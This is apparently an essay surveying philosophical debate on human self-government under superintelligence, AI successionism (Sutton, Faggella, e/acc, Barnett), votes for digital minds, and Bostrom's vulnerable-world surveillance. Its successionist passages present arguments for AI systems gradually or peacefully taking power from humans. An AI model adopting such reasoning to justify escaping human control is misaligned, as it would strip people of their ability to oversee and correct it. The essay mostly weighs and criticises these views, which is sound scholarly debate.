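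Nozick's "result machine" is a better model of life under a superintelligence than his more famous experience machine, because people would still have real children and climb real mountains. The result machine would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself, and Nozick found something disturbing in such machines "living our lives for us." *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a small one that already exists. A friend of Zhou's asked Claude to improve the tool-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, in which software plays the video game as fast as possible, and after a couple of days of prompting he had a world record in a game he had never run.

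Intuitions about Nozick's machines may partly reflect a preference for whatever people have now. In a 2010 experiment, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told people that they had been in an experience machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. Close to half preferred to stay. People who had grown up under a benevolent AI might also prefer to keep it, and might find the idea of governing themselves as strange as Nozick's readers find the idea of entering the machine.

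Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the longest attempt to describe a life in which nobody needs to do anything. He distinguishes the loss of jobs, which would leave people free for hobbies and families, from a deeper redundancy in which machines are also better at what people do in their free time. You wouldn't need to exercise if a pill kept you fit, and your child might learn more from a robot than from you. Bostrom still thinks life could be very good. People could enjoy themselves, appreciate beauty, and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would also remain because they require a particular person, as when a friend wants you to sing at her wedding even though others sing better.

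Self-government seems to be a purpose of this last kind, because even a machine that gives people good laws can't give them laws they made themselves. People could keep a parliament as an artificial goal, like golf, but its members would know that their votes decided nothing.

Kelsey Piper is less cheerful about such futures in her essay "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?" (2026). In the passage that Hanania quotes in his reply, she says people could do "so much better" with powerful AI than a world they were "unhappily resigned to." She objects that these futures make poor use of so much wealth. This gives even people who care only about results a reason to keep control, because if they dislike the world that AI is building, they can change it only while they have some power over it.

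Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, worries about worlds that are "just kind of blah." One example, borrowed from the writer Clara Collier, is the Duke of Saint-Simon, who lived at the court of Louis XIV, the richest in Europe. He spent much of his life in legal disputes about heraldic emblems and who could wear which hat in front of a duke, and he hated the king partly for giving the work of government to talented commoners. His class had lost much of its political power and was still fighting for recognition, but over trivial things. The example suggests that comfort doesn't end the need for status. It is weaker evidence that losing power made Saint-Simon petty, since dukes with real power could be petty too.

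Chapman (2026) writes in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* that the world might become incomprehensible, but people who survived and remained human would not be all that different. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster.) Most people already find meaning in family, friendship and skill more than in politics. The argument from a good life therefore supports leaving people real things to do more strongly than leaving them in charge of the state. But they may need some control of the state to keep those things available.

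### One vote among billions

Most people already have very little control over collective decisions. Many of the students Fondacaro has taught were the first in their families to go to university, and they grew up in places where people they would never meet made the decisions that shaped their lives. He says that having no control is normal for them.

The arithmetic supports him. If 8 billion people voted in a world election by each tossing a fair coin, one vote would have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of deciding the result. If each voter were even slightly more likely to choose one side, say 50.1% to 49.9%, the chance would be practically zero. Giving up such a small chance seems like no loss.

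But small shares can add up to a lot of control. In a company with a million small shareholders, any one of them could swap their shares for non-voting ones that pay the same dividend and never notice the difference. If all of them did, nobody could dismiss the managers. A handover would be like everyone making the swap at once, so comparing it with the loss of a single vote understates what people would lose. Citizens can also combine their shares by forming parties and unions, and politicians act differently when they expect this.

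Kolodny has another answer. He agrees that a single vote gives its owner almost no control, and concludes that control is not why the vote matters. The women who campaigned for the vote were asking for one share among millions, and they cared about it partly because a country that refused it to them treated them as inferior. As an argument against AI rule, this has the same limit as before, because a superintelligence that gave nobody a vote would not single anyone out as inferior.

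### Who pays for self-rule?

Many people would trade some self-government for safety. In March 2022, El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, began a state of emergency that suspended basic legal rights, and the police arrested more than 80,000 people. The official murder rate fell from above 50 per 100,000 in 2018 to about 2 in 2024. Voters re-elected Bukele that year with about 85% of the vote, although the constitution had long seemed to forbid a second consecutive term. People who have lived under gangs have good reason to value safety more than term limits. But in July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits, which may make it hard for voters to reverse the trade.

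The objection is stronger when one group's self-rule harms another group. A healthy majority might vote to keep control while patients die of diseases a ruling AI would have cured. Societies do let some people die to protect others' control over some things, such as when they refuse to take kidneys by force even though patients die waiting for transplants. But unlike a person's control over their own kidney, a vote is partly power over the patients. Arneson's point about power over others is most persuasive here.

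A partial answer is that people need not hand control to AI to get cures from it. Suppose that permanent AI rule would prevent 50 million deaths a year, and that AI systems people could dismiss would prevent 45 million. Self-rule would then result in 5 million more deaths a year, not 50 million. That would still be a terrible loss, and someone who defends self-rule has to be willing to say whether keeping it justifies those deaths. If the two arrangements saved equally many lives, keeping control would cause no extra deaths.

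Sick people have also used self-government to help themselves. In October 1988, ACT UP's AIDS activists surrounded the US Food and Drug Administration's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Within a few years, regulators had made such drugs available to many patients who could not join clinical trials. The activists won this change from officials who had to answer to the public. A perfect ruler would have acted without the protest, but patients with an imperfect ruler would want to be able to protest again.

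### What people say they want

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026:

| Pollster and month | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | 59% say the use of AI is moving too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | 55% say companies should stop (12%) or slow down (43%) |
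| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | 77% say companies should stop (30%) or slow down (47%) until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | 71% say AI is advancing too quickly |

Chance can't explain the 22-point gap between the Quinnipiac and CBS News polls, which were about a week apart, because the margins of error are between 2.5 and 3.5 points. The wording probably explains much of it, because Quinnipiac mentioned safety in its answer choices and CBS News didn't. The worry crosses party lines, since most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast in three of the four polls with figures by party. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI even though they want it to slow down.

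AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. But people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to give up any innovation for more control. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many people evidently want AI under human control without trusting either party to manage it.

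In autumn 2025, an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults about superintelligence itself. Of these, 64% thought either that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. Because the 64% combines both groups, it can't show how many people would refuse a benevolent superintelligence.

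Blue Rose Research polled just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies regard as success. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. A world without work appealed to only 20%, while 65% opposed it. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", and that developers are asking them to risk extinction for a future they don't want.

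This is the best evidence so far that the public objects to something besides the danger. But it doesn't establish that people value self-government for its own sake. Respondents who are told that an AI ruler would be benevolent may not believe it, and may reject the ruler because they expect it to turn bad. Answers also depend heavily on the options offered. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. When CBS News also offered the option of slowing development, only 12% said companies should stop it.

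Surveys of Americans also leave out people in poorer countries, who may have more to gain. A better test would be to ask people about a specific trade, such as accepting permanent AI rule in return for twenty more healthy years of life, and then vary the number of years.

For an instrumentalist, these polls matter mainly as evidence about what would make people's lives go well, and people can be wrong about that. Estlund holds that rule over people needs a justification they could reasonably accept, so the polls matter more directly on his view. Widespread refusal makes it harder to claim that all reasonable people would accept such a justification, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

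Opinion could also change, and a majority might one day vote for a handover. Respect for self-government doesn't clearly require a country to honour that vote. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choices. A permanent handover would bind the minority who voted against it and everyone born afterwards. A majority could delegate as much as it liked to AI without this problem, as long as the next generation could vote to take it back.

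## Do the interests of AI successors count against human control?

Pettit's argument about the kindly master also applies when people are the masters. If people would be unfree under a benevolent superintelligence they could never remove, an AI system with interests of its own might be unfree under people who could switch it off whenever they liked. Anyone who thinks self-government matters apart from its results has to explain why only humans should have it.

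Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog would hand authority to AI systems because they would make better decisions. Successionists care more about the nature of the AI systems, though they disagree about why it matters.

### Descendants, worthy successors and the "will of the universe"

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and called his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute." He thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first.

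Richard Sutton, who considers succession inevitable, welcomes it for a similar reason. He tells Patel that people can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but they will understand the AI they design, which will then design more AI. He ranks this change with the formation of stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose whether to celebrate AI systems as their offspring or be horrified by them. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a 2023 talk in which Sutton said that some AI systems might be more like citizens than tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

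Patel answers that kinship isn't a good enough reason to hand over power. The Nazis were human, but nobody would want to leave the future to them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Sutton that people should steer towards good futures, but sees no need to accept AI dominance as the only option.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself." He cares much less about its kinship with humans. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Sigal Samuel of Vox describes hearing him speak at a New York symposium. Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to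 a flame that humanity carries, and asked whether people should let AI take it if AI could spread it much further. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they did not necessarily agree with him. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and values the growth of intelligence for its own sake. Its founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the physical claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and use it up faster. It describes life, intelligence and capitalism as results of this tendency. The movement aims to follow this "will of the universe" by speeding it up, and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

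The best-known successionist remark is second-hand. According to Samuel, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Speciesism means giving a being less weight merely because it belongs to another species. The physicist Max Tegmark heard them argue at a party. In his account in *Life 3.0* (2017), Page thought digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people let it be free.

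Musk now sometimes sounds more like Page. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. He didn't quite say that, since AI could travel to the stars while people went on governing the Earth.

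Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group, who reject succession by AI but want transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers, to replace the biological species. People at large could keep control in that future if everyone could choose whether to change and those who refused still had a say, but they would lose it if only a few could afford the change and then ruled the rest.

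Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionist ideas spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and believing that replacing humanity would be desirable, heroic or inevitable brings relief. This may well explain some of the ideas' appeal, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People can also take comfort in believing that machines could never matter morally, especially if they own many machines.

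### The case from impartiality

A simpler argument is that if AI systems can suffer, or have projects they care about, their interests count whether or not they are humanity's children or superiors, and it would be arbitrary to ignore those interests because the systems run on silicon. On this view, permanent human rule could wrong such systems, perhaps in enormous numbers.

Matthew Barnett argues on these grounds that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be a good thing. Like Millidge, he compares people to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, but he is more hopeful. Because the economy was growing, aristocrats could lose power without becoming poorer, and most other people gained a great deal. Barnett thinks that AI systems could likewise pursue their own goals and trade with people, who would live off their property as retired people do. He also doesn't think people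 would have to be stronger than AI systems to be safe, since the law already protects individuals who would be helpless against the rest of society combined.

A made-up example shows what such a future might look like. People begin with 100 units of wealth and earn 5% a year, while AI systems begin with 1 unit and earn 20%. Both reinvest everything:

| | Today | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years |
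|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's wealth | 100 | 265 | 704 | 1,868 |
| AI systems' wealth | 1 | 38 | 1,470 | 56,348 |
| People's share of the total | 99% | 87% | 32% | 3% |

After 60 years people are almost 19 times richer, as Barnett would hope, and own about 3% of the world. Whether they keep even that depends on who enforces the law. The law protects weak individuals today partly because everyone else is also weak alone and wants the same protection. AI systems that owned almost everything might have no such reason to protect human property. One of Barnett's critics asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests.

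English aristocrats are also an unusually fortunate example. After 1917, Russian aristocrats lost their estates, and many were killed or fled abroad. The change was easier in England because aristocrats could join the people replacing them. Their sons went into banking and married the daughters of industrialists. Humans could join AI successors in this way only if they could become something like them.

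Barnett's comparison works better as moral criticism. Aristocrats had no right to keep power merely because they were used to having it, and people can't defend their own rule over AI systems that way either. But the farm labourers who demanded the vote already existed, and the existing order was harming them. A society deciding whether to build AI systems with interests of their own can avoid wronging them by not building them.

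Developers might try to avoid the problem by building AI systems that want to serve and so would not object to human rule. But if parents raised a child to enjoy being a slave, few people would accept the child's contentment as an excuse.

### Would a successor feel anything?

All of this depends on AI systems having experiences, or at least interests. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long compared several AI systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Asking an AI system whether it has experiences doesn't help much, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

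The e/acc notes say there is "no need to worry" about creating intelligent "zombies", minds that feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete them. But nobody knows whether consciousness is necessary for intelligent behaviour. Chess programs beat every human player, apparently without feeling anything. If experience uses energy and adds nothing to performance, competition would tend to remove it.

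In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines this leading to a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. Faggella's flame would have gone out, though the civilization might look more impressive than ever from the outside.

People can take AI welfare seriously and still oppose letting AI systems replace humanity, because it is uncertain whether those systems can suffer or enjoy anything. A 20% chance that a billion AI systems can suffer is a strong reason to treat them carefully. But it also leaves an 80% chance that, if they replaced humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy the future.

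### Is a more intelligent mind worth more?

Faggella's argument also depends on a successor being worth more than the people it replaces. Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that most philosophers think nothing has higher moral standing than a human being. They often say that humans have "full" moral status, which suggests that no higher status is possible. Schwitzgebel asks whether some future being might still deserve priority over people, as people are usually thought to deserve priority over frogs.

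Intelligence alone is a poor reason to give an AI successor priority over humans. Few people think a surgeon should save a physicist before a toddler because the physicist is better at mathematics. A more plausible reason is that the successor could have a richer or happier life, and so gain more from the same resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries". If they were possible, someone who wanted only to maximise total welfare might have to give them nearly all resources.

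This conclusion makes many people doubt the theory. By the same reasoning, the successor would have to give way to anything that could enjoy itself more. Even a being with much stronger claims than ours would have them only once it existed. On a person-affecting view, nobody loses anything if people never create it, so they have no duty to make room for it. The case for a worthy successor is therefore much stronger on the impersonal view that Bostrom used in *Astronomical Waste*.

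### What a successor might leave out

Successionists usually name some general quality that AI would have more of. A writer on LessWrong points out that the obvious candidates, such as complexity and entropy, give bad results when taken to extremes. On one standard mathematical definition, the most complex string of symbols is a random one. Entropy is highest when everything has spread out into a thin gas. Energy use, which interests e/acc, has the same problem, because a forest fire uses up energy faster than the forest did.

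The physics may also be correct without giving anyone a reason to advance the process it describes. One reader of the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her to die and her body to feed younger organisms. The doctor could be right about the nitrogen cycle and still have no reason to let her die.

The LessWrong writer compares a successionist to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied than real ones. People would refuse because they couldn't list everything they valued about the forest, and the replacement would keep only what was on the list. Another user replied that a better forest is easy to imagine, such as one without mosquitoes, whose trees are as large as the old redwoods that loggers have mostly cut down. The reply is fair, and AI might improve on humanity in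 a similar way. But people could walk through the new forest and replant the old species if they were disappointed, whereas they couldn't judge or reverse their own replacement once they were extinct.

A successor might also fail by its own standards. Another LessWrong writer imagines replacing all ants with new ones that are as clever as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests or feed their young. The new ants would soon die out, with no old ants left to replace them. Evolution may have given humans habits that matter just as much and that nobody has identified. The comparison understates what a superintelligence could do, since it could study the history of the species it replaced, which the new ants could not. The risk still gives even someone who cares only about the long-term growth of intelligence a reason to keep people around.

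### Votes for digital minds

Suppose that some AI systems have experiences and matter as much as people. Most democracies accept that adult citizens should have equal votes, that they may have as many children as they like, and that the majority should usually decide. If the same principles applied to digital minds, humans could lose their majority without anyone breaking a law. A thousand digital citizens whose number doubled every month would outnumber 250 million human voters within a year and a half.

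Shulman and Bostrom point out that copying could also let people buy elections. If running a copy on election day cost $10, 250 million loyal copies would cost $2.5 billion, about a sixth of what candidates and their supporters spent on the 2024 US federal elections.

Having moral status doesn't automatically give someone a vote. Children, tourists and most foreign residents matter as much as anyone else and still can't vote in national elections. They all need protection from cruelty, and digital minds with experiences would too. But it would be hard to justify denying a whole class of permanent residents any say forever. Children grow up, and foreign residents can usually apply for citizenship or go home, but a digital mind might have no other home.

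Some rules would limit the effect of copying without treating digital minds as inferior. A country could make every new citizen wait 18 years for a vote, as human children do. It could give one vote to each family of copies. Or it could require the most important laws to win separate majorities of humans and digital minds, as certain laws in Belgium must win majorities of both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking members of parliament.

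Under the last of these rules, digital minds would share power but couldn't outvote humanity on the most important questions. This arrangement might not last, because if there were a thousand digital citizens for every human, the human veto would begin to resemble that of the House of Lords, which lost its power to block most legislation in 1911. Anyone who thinks humans should always have the final say needs a reason to favour humans even over beings that matter equally.

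### Taking humanity's side

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defends favouring humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He denies that it is like racism or sexism. A racist who has to defend treating people differently will usually invent some further reason, such as a supposed difference in intelligence. Williams thinks people need no reason to help someone beyond the fact that he or she is human. He also denies that this depends on humans being important to the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view and so nothing is important to it. In his view, humans are important to humans, and people can make moral judgements only from within human life.

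Williams then imagines fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who arrive on Earth, study humanity carefully, and decide that the world would be better without it. Someone convinced by their argument might feel obliged to help them. Williams thinks the only question left to ask that person is which side they are on.

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who popularized the word "speciesism", replied that people ask Williams's question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubt look like treason. If loyalty to a group needs no justification, a racist could claim to need none either. Singer is right that the question can't settle how humans should treat everyone else. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not take the other child's kidney for her own. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to be replaced, or to build a replacement, without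 justifying the torture of AI systems that can suffer.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery takes a position close to Williams's. She would rather that humanity's actual descendants spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total value than an AI would. But if extinction is nearly certain anyway, she thinks building a worthy AI successor might be worth trying.

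Some people don't share this attachment to human descendants. One commenter on LessWrong felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilization, and expected neither to have familiar values. Williams's argument gives someone like that little reason to favor humans. But billions of people do care about human descendants and would have to live through the succession, and the commenter's indifference gives them little reason to accept it.

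### Between control and surrender

Joe Carlsmith wrote the ten essays in "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (2024) while working at Open Philanthropy. He questions both the wish to control the future and the wish to give up that control.

The first essay describes Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among Alaskan grizzly bears and thought of them as friends. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith admires the gentleness with which Treadwell approached animals so unlike himself, and wants people to bring some of it to AI systems, which may turn out to be minds that deserve care. But Treadwell's gentleness didn't make the bears safe, and people can treat AI systems with respect without trusting them with their lives.

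Carlsmith is equally wary of people who trust nobody but themselves. One common argument for controlling AI is that human values are fragile, so a powerful AI with slightly different values would create a world with almost nothing good in it. Carlsmith points out that other people's values differ from yours too. If every small difference becomes disastrous when someone has enough power, the argument would also give you a reason to stop your neighbours from controlling the future, and everyone who took it seriously would compete to become a dictator.

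People with different values mostly avoid this by respecting one another's property, keeping agreements and leaving each other alone. Carlsmith thinks humans should consider extending such norms to AI systems with strange goals. These norms also rule out most of what people fear from AI. If an AI killed people or took their homes, humans could object without proving that their values were better than the AI's.

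Norms of this kind work among people partly because no one person is strong enough to ignore them, but a superintelligence might be. They also give little guidance on how to divide resources that nobody owns yet, such as distant galaxies. Still, they let people resist a takeover without insisting that humans control everything forever. Carlsmith has since discussed the subject with Faggella in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. The successor in that title is a whole civilization, which could still include people.

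### Are AI successors like children?

In "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who fear AI successors often fear something that happens anyway, since people have always lost control to descendants whose values differed from theirs. A devout Londoner in 1700 would probably have found modern views on religion, marriage and monarchy appalling, and had no way to prevent them. Hanson sees no good reason to demand more control over artificial descendants than over biological ones. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues, in a newsletter published by Forethought, that human values will change dramatically over long periods whether or not AI takes charge.

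He is right that people today can't reasonably expect the people of the year 3000 to agree with them. Trying to guarantee agreement would mean locking in today's values, including the mistaken ones. But defenders of human control don't have to want that. When the Londoner's great-grandchildren changed the law, people still governed themselves, and later generations could change the law again.

Children also resemble their parents in ways that AI systems do not. They get hungry, fall in love and fear death, and they spend years learning from adults before they have any power. Each generation takes decades to replace the last, so old and young live under the same laws for most of their lives. A company could make a million copies of an AI system in an afternoon, and none would have these needs or a childhood. Hanson could answer that today's models inherit much of human culture because they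 learn from human writing. That may make them more like us than the aliens in Williams's essay are, but they can learn about human needs such as hunger without having them.

Panickssery compares our evolution from apes with an imagined history in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might run the world very well, but the chimpanzees would have no descendants in it.

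Sutton's own description further weakens the comparison between AI and children. He celebrates AI because people will design it instead of replicating themselves, and children are his example of replication. Parents can't choose most of a child's character, which is partly why they have to let the child become someone else. Developers choose far more about an AI system, and they may choose what sells. If the system later wants power, their decisions will be part of the reason.

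The comparison with parenthood is strongest as an argument against keeping AI systems under human authority forever. Patel suggests raising them as good parents raise children, by giving them sound values without planning their whole lives. Even loving parents would be wrong never to let a grown child make a decision. But parents can let a child leave home without giving up their own house or votes.

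## Would holding technology back put a few people in charge?

Holding back a technology carries some risk of putting a few people in charge, because someone has to enforce the ban. An enforcer strong enough to stop every laboratory on Earth might also be strong enough to ignore voters. If a single government or company ran the world, almost nobody would have a say, even if humans rather than AI still made every important decision.

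### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not invented one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

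His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could close every physics department, but somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them.

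The hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the world as it is now. States can't watch everyone, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would be willing to destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

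He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost everyone |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first will survive | Global governance |
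| 2b | Huge numbers of people gain from slightly harmful acts | Global warming of 15–20°C | Rules that every state has to adopt |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk of disaster | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone is cautious |

A race to build superintelligence could be a type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor.

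Type 1 is the hardest to police. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. If each attack could kill billions and the police had a 99.99% chance of stopping each one, there would still be about a 55% chance that at least one succeeded.

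To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and its cameras and microphones record constantly. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can dispatch a drone or the police. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom does not recommend building the system. He says he has left out most of the arguments against surveillance and global governance, which a full assessment would have to include. He calls building the system and keeping it on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve its use.

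### Is the remedy worse than the danger?

Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Humanity's survival so far only weakly supports his doubt, because a civilization destroyed by its own technology would not be around to discuss it.

A more serious problem is that a world government would be a single point of failure, as Bostrom acknowledges. Suppose that any government has a 0.5% chance each year of falling to a tyrant. Among 200 countries, about one would fall each year, but the others could shelter its refugees and show its citizens a better way to live. A world government with the same yearly risk would have about a 39% chance of falling within a century, and there would be no other countries to help. If the tyrant also controlled the Panopticon, people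 would struggle to organise against the regime.

Surveillance might also give people a new grievance and so increase the number who want to destroy things. In response to worries about tyranny, Bostrom argues that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might keep governments from rushing to build a much harsher one after the first attack. That is possible, but the careful builders would have to keep control of the system during the panic.

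He also rejects a general halt to invention, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Policing and global governance are meant to make continued invention safe. The demand for total surveillance therefore comes from technology that makes destruction easy, and people who avoided developing that technology would have less need for surveillance.

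### Thiel and the one-world state

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears attempts to hold technology back more than the dangers they are meant to prevent. He answers Bostrom in an interview the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. Thiel describes the choice as one between Armageddon and the Antichrist, a ruler who takes over the world by promising to save it. But most of his argument doesn't depend on the theology.

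Thiel starts from two novels of the early twentieth century in which a charismatic man comes to rule the world. Neither explains convincingly why people let him. Thiel thinks the nuclear age provides the explanation, which is fear. Few people would ordinarily want a surveillance state, but its promise of "peace and safety" is far more appealing when the alternative is the destruction of everything. To stop dangerous AI, somebody would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere." No outside power could check a world state, which Thiel compares to East Germany with no possibility of escape.

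He thinks stopping technology would corrupt politics too. If the economy doesn't grow, people can gain only at one another's expense, and he expects such a society to become more totalitarian. In remarks that Arc quotes, he says that existential risk "pushes us towards stagnation and distracts us from it." He accepts that the technologies are dangerous and advises worrying about both dangers, but more about the world state, because hardly anyone worries about it. Neglect is a good reason to pay more attention to a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is more likely or worse.

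Eighty years of fearing nuclear weapons, Thiel's best example, have produced treaties, inspectors and nine separate nuclear arsenals, but no world state. Bostrom concludes from the same history that states may fail to cooperate even when everyone can see the danger, which is nearly the opposite of Thiel's lesson.

Fear has done more to increase surveillance within countries. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and the National Security Agency later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended that programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. So Thiel is right that frightened people accept powers they would normally refuse. Americans could withdraw this power because they still had a free press and an elected legislature.

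His argument about stagnation applies to a society that gives up growth, and slowing one technology does not necessarily mean giving up growth. Japan's economy grew very slowly for most of the three decades after 1990, and the country remained a stable democracy.

Thiel's later statements are more sweeping. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he called critics of technology "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to The Week's *Religion*. In July 2026 he and Sam Wolfe published their second essay on the subject in the religious journal First Things. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that their Antichrist, a kindly administrator who talks about safety and global coordination, closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. Thiel's argument could be correct even if it is convenient for him. Lichtenberg's stronger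 objection is that nobody can discuss a regulation on its merits if every regulator is helping the Antichrist.

The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes an interview in which the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether such a ruler wouldn't use the military and surveillance tools that Thiel is funding. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people and still couldn't listen to everyone. The Panopticon is affordable only because AI does most of the monitoring. Advancing technology would therefore make a world state much easier to run, though holding it back might lead to one.

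### "Regulatory capture"

Rules can also concentrate power on a smaller scale. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, often by keeping out new competitors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in "We Must Pace the Frontier". In a second part in November, he set out a plan for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without a general halt. Axios reported in December, in "AI leaders beg", that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and used to be his AI czar, had criticized the plan as regulatory capture.

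Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft safety bill, which he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post. The bill would cover any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computer operations, and he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This could happen without any change to the bill if computing keeps getting cheaper. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost about $1.6 million in ten years.

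Large companies can also afford compliance more easily. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process that would be much harder for startups and open-source developers. If certification cost $20 million, a startup might have to close, but a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend only 0.1% of it.

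Capture has happened in other industries. From 1938 to 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new major airline to the interstate routes it controlled. But Congress deregulated the airlines and later abolished the board.

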